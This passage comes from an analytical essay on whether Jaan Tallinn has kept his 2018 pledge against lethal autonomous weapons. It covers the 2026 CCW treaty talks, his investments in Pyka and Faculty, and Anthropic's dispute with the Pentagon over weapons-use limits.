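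Two incidents are too few to establish an error rate, and nobody has published a comparison with human pilots under similar conditions. Neither the defenders' claim about precision nor Tallinn's doubts have therefore been tested in combat. His warning that a machine's mistake could start a war has not been tested either, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting.

### A chip that anyone can buy

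Alexander Kmentt, who designed the Vienna conference, told Tirone that classical arms control has limits for technology with civilian uses, and the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia supports him. Nvidia told the New York Times that the Jetson Orin is a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups. Inspectors who could count missiles could hardly count every small computer that someone might fit into a drone.

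The same wreckage is evidence against the export controls he suggested instead. Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia, but investigators have found such modules in several types of Russian weapon, and the company says resellers offer them widely. Export controls are unlikely to stop a determined government from getting a cheap part that is legal almost everywhere else.

A treaty could avoid some of this difficulty by prohibiting conduct rather than components. States could agree not to deploy weapons that select people as targets, whatever chips the weapons contain. Such a rule would be hard to verify, but it would give governments and courts a standard to apply when evidence emerges, as it did in July.

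### Geneva, November 2026

Tallinn's opinion was that states could leave an arms race if they chose, and that the CCW was "completely paralysed" by its consensus rule. The actions of states in 2026 tested both views.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. In July he called these weapons "morally repugnant" and called for a global ban, according to *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* (Hale, 2026). On 22 October, Bot Mutiny reports, 50 states including France, Germany and Italy asked the CCW for a strict negotiating mandate. Under their plan, a group of experts would negotiate for 25 days in Geneva during 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year.

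The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text changed over the week. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed weaker alternatives to nearly every important word. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft no longer promised a treaty, but it still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

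States adopted that version shortly before five. They have until 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus, and it may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules.

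Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he blames the United States as well as Russia. Before the conference, the US had opposed a timetable for binding rules. But the evidence against Russia is stronger for the final night, because Løvold's account of it mentions only Russian objections. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Max Tegmark of FLI complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

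Tallinn's judgement of the CCW has held up well. The conference did produce a decision, so "completely" was a slight exaggeration, but one country removed the substance from a proposal that most of the others supported. The evidence supports his optimism about states less well. More than 100 of them wanted a new law, but the country that had used a self-targeting drone in Zaporizhzhia four months earlier would not even agree to negotiate. This is what one would expect from Michael's argument about rivals.

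Supporters can still take the matter to the UN General Assembly, as FLI has wanted since at least 2024. No single state could veto a treaty there, but Russia could decline to join it. Rosenquist accepts that common rules would not stop a government determined to attack civilians, but argues that they would help other countries hold it to account. A treaty might also create some of the stigma that the 2018 pledge called for. If Estonia joined and Russia did not, Estonia would give up weapons that Russia could keep. How much this would weaken Estonia depends on how useful the weapons are in its defence, and there is little evidence on that from Bakhmut or Zaporizhzhia.

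## Whether Tallinn has kept the promise

### What would count as support

Tallinn promised to "neither participate in nor support" lethal autonomous weapons. Nobody polices the promise. He is an investor, not a weapons engineer, so whether he has kept it depends mostly on what "support" covers, which the pledge does not define.

On a narrow reading, Tallinn would break the pledge by building such a weapon, selling one or putting money directly into making one. The signatories promised not to support the weapons themselves, but that promise didn't extend to every company that might contribute a part. They also accepted that armed forces would use AI, and presumably that companies would sell it to them. A broader reading soon becomes unworkable. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia carried an Nvidia computer, but it would be odd to conclude that every signatory with Nvidia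 shares in a pension fund had broken the pledge.

On a broad reading, owning part of a company whose technology could go into these weapons is enough to break the pledge. "Support" ought to cover something that "participate" does not, and for an investor that is most obviously money. The signatories also wanted to make the weapons disreputable, which is hard to do while profiting from them. Tallinn also has more influence over a company than someone who holds its shares through a pension. He often backs young companies, so his money goes to the business itself rather than to a previous shareholder, and he can ask the founders what they plan to build.

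Taken literally, the broad reading covers too much, because almost any capable software could be used in a weapon. It becomes reasonable if it applies only when a company works on lethal autonomous weapons or lets a customer use its technology for them, and the investor knows this and stays invested.

### The disclosed investments

No published report appears to show Tallinn working on lethal autonomous weapons or funding them, but the public record of his investments is patchy. He invests through a firm called Metaplanet, which had more than 150 startups in its portfolio by 2023, according to its company profile. Clera's *Metaplanet*, a page that tracks the firm's holdings, lists 39 and describes ten, none of them as a weapons maker. More than a hundred companies are missing from that list, and small stakes in private companies often go unreported, so the lack of a report does not prove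 that he has no such investment.

Of the ten, Pyka comes closest to the subject of the pledge. The Californian company makes autonomous electric aircraft for spraying crops and carrying cargo. When it announced a $40 million funding round, Pyka (2024) named Metaplanet among the investors. The company had delivered three aircraft to the US Air Force earlier that year and planned to spend some of the new money on carrying supplies through contested areas for the US Defense Department and its allies. Pyka called the aircraft "dual-use" in the announcement's headline, so Metaplanet almost certainly knew about the military purpose.

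A year later the company announced DropShip, a drone for military and humanitarian missions. Pyka (2025) listed its uses as airdrops, surveillance, communications and support for smaller unmanned craft, and did not mention weapons. Two days later, Pyka (2025) announced that the Air Force had selected DropShip for a small-business research contract.

DropShip flies itself, but it doesn't decide whom to kill, and the pledge does not rule out military work such as resupplying troops. Surveillance is closer to what the pledge opposes, since the signatories worried about autonomous weapons connected to surveillance systems. If a drone only sends pictures to a person, though, that person still decides whether to attack. An aircraft that can drop supplies within 150 feet of a chosen point could presumably drop explosives too, but it would be a lethal autonomous weapon only if software also selected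 the people to attack. Pyka's announcements give no sign of that.

The facts about Faculty, a London AI consultancy, are less clear. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reported from company filings that Metaplanet owned just under 9% of it. Tallinn had been an early investor and had also given Faculty cryptocurrency, worth about $750,000 at the time of the gifts, which paid for research on making AI fair, private, robust and explainable.

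*AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025), published in the Guardian in January 2025, reports that Faculty was developing AI for military drones. Rainbow Radio Online's repost of the story, *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025), adds that Faculty's work with another company, Hadean, reportedly did not include weapons targeting. Faculty cited confidentiality agreements and would not say whether it was working on drones that could apply lethal force.

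Faculty's refusal to answer is not an admission, and it is unclear whether Metaplanet still owned shares by then. If it did, Faculty is the hardest of Tallinn's known investments to clear, because a shareholder of that size could have asked the company the Guardian's question privately. The question probably no longer applies, because the consultancy Accenture has since bought Faculty. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reports that Accenture agreed to the purchase in January 2026, and de la Maza's *Accenture Acquires AI Firm Faculty, Boosts Tech Capabilities* dates the completion to 16 March.

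On the narrow reading, then, nothing in the record shows a breach.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is the best test of the broad reading. Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, but it is not certain that he still holds shares. If he sold them before Anthropic took a Pentagon contract in July 2025, the contract raises no difficulty for him. It is harder to say what follows if he kept them.

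Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) valued the contract at $200 million. This was probably the maximum, since Small Wars Journal's *What’s behind the Anthropic-Pentagon dispute?* (2026) described the sum at risk as "up to" $200 million. According to Fast Company's *Anthropic’s autonomous weapons stance could prove out of step with modern war* (2026), the contract barred the military from using Anthropic's models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans.

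The Pentagon came to see these limits as unacceptable. SecurityWeek reports that, by Emil Michael's account, the dispute grew out of a debate about using AI in Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence programme that would put US weapons in space. If Anthropic's terms really hindered shooting down missiles, they were stricter than the pledge, because FLI's definition excludes purely defensive systems.

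Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, gives the timeline. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the 27th to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

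Officials had threatened to cancel the contract and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the government typically applies to foreign adversaries (Fortune, 2026). A senior official also told Semafor that Hegseth would use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to comply (*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). Using both the label and the Act would seem inconsistent, because it would treat Claude as both too risky to use and too valuable to do without.

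The Pentagon denied that it wanted to take people out of targeting decisions. In a separate article, Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides might be defining "autonomous" differently. That is plausible, because the gun turret whose operator approves every shot would count as human-controlled under FLI's definition, but a more cautious company might well disagree.

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. She concluded that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic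 a supply chain risk*.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

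### What the exclusion does for Tallinn

The pledge rules out support for lethal autonomous weapons but allows other military work, so a contract with the Pentagon does not in itself break it. Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of Claude in such weapons. An officer could ask Claude to summarise intelligence, or even to suggest a target, and a person would still decide whether to attack. Someone might object to these uses on other grounds, but Tallinn did not promise to avoid them.

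Anthropic also kept the exclusion when this put the contract at risk. If Tallinn was still a shareholder in February 2026, he part-owned a company that was refusing to let its largest type of government customer use its technology for these weapons. That would not breach the pledge even on the broad reading, with the two conditions that make it workable.

This defence has two weaknesses. An AI company would find it hard to see what a military customer does with its model on classified systems, so the exclusion depended partly on the Pentagon's good faith. Also, Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Fortune quoted on the dispute, described Anthropic as saying that its technology was not reliable enough for life-and-death situations on the battlefield. That objection would no longer apply once the models were good enough. The pledge contains no such condition, and Tallinn argued in Vienna that accurate weapons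 would be dangerous too, so he and the company could agree about the weapons of 2026 but not about those of 2030.

The answer would change if Anthropic accepted "any lawful use". The US government holds that autonomous weapons can be lawful, so accepting that phrase would in effect lift the ban. If the military then used Claude to select people as targets, and Tallinn knew this and kept his shares, he would have broken his promise on the broad reading. On the narrow reading, he would have broken it only if he invested more money, which is a good reason to think that reading is too lenient for an investor. If the Pentagon instead deceived Anthropic and used Claude this way without its knowledge, whether Tallinn had kept his promise would depend on what he did after finding out.

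Tallinn does not seem to have commented publicly on the dispute, and no accusation that he broke the pledge seems to have attracted much attention. Huamani's report of the September ruling, for example, does not mention him. This is weak evidence in his favour, because few people following a fight between Hegseth and Amodei would have had reason to look up a promise that one of the company's early investors made in 2018.

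His silence is still a little surprising. The dispute put autonomous weapons on front pages for weeks, and he had invested in the company and signed a public pledge on the subject. He may have thought a comment from an investor would look self-interested, or he may have left it to others.

### Why he invests in companies he thinks dangerous

Tallinn gave two main reasons for investing in AI companies when he was interviewed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in April 2021, the month before Anthropic announced its funding round. The first was access. He knew both the people worried about AI and the people building it, and a small investment gave him "a ticket" to bring them together. He joked that he invested so that he could hang around in the companies' kitchens talking about the dangers of AI, and said he had actually done so.

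His second reason was that the companies would raise the money without him, so he tried to take the place of investors who must maximise profit. Because he was investing his own money, he could afford to forgo profits, especially if a company's founders decided that a particular military contract was a mistake.

Five years later Anthropic's founders faced almost exactly that choice and turned down the Pentagon's terms. Their decision supports Tallinn's more modest claim that some founders will put a limit on military use ahead of revenue. It does not show that his approach succeeded, because there is no evidence that he influenced the decision, and a company with many later investors does not depend on the patience of one early backer.

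The freedom he described also ends when someone buys the company. Google bought DeepMind, in which he had invested, and Accenture bought Faculty. After such a sale, an early investor who was willing to forgo a military contract no longer has a say in whether the company takes one.

The argument that someone else would invest in Tallinn's place could not excuse a breach either. A person who sells guns to a warlord can also say, perhaps truthfully, that another dealer would have made the sale. Tallinn's promise to stay out of autonomous weapons did not depend on whether his absence would make a difference. His reasoning may justify holding shares in an AI laboratory he considers dangerous, which the pledge does not forbid, but it would not justify a stake in a company building weapons that choose their own human targets.

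### What he has done for the pledge's aims

The signatories promised to have no part in lethal autonomous weapons, but they also wanted laws and stigma against them, and Tallinn's record on that second aim is easier to assess. He helped to found and fund the institute that organised the pledge, and he gave the keynote in Vienna. Few other signatories have probably done as much.

It is unclear how much of Tallinn's money has gone to work on autonomous weapons. He reports in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that his donations funded $51 million of grants that year, comfortably more than he had committed to give. That total does not show what share, if any, went to such work, but his stated priorities barely mention autonomous weapons, which suggests the share was small.

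Campaigning for a ban would not make up for funding the weapons, if Tallinn ever did so, but it gives him more to lose than most signatories. If a journalist found that he had a stake in a company that makes them, the story would damage FLI's case for a treaty as well as his own reputation.
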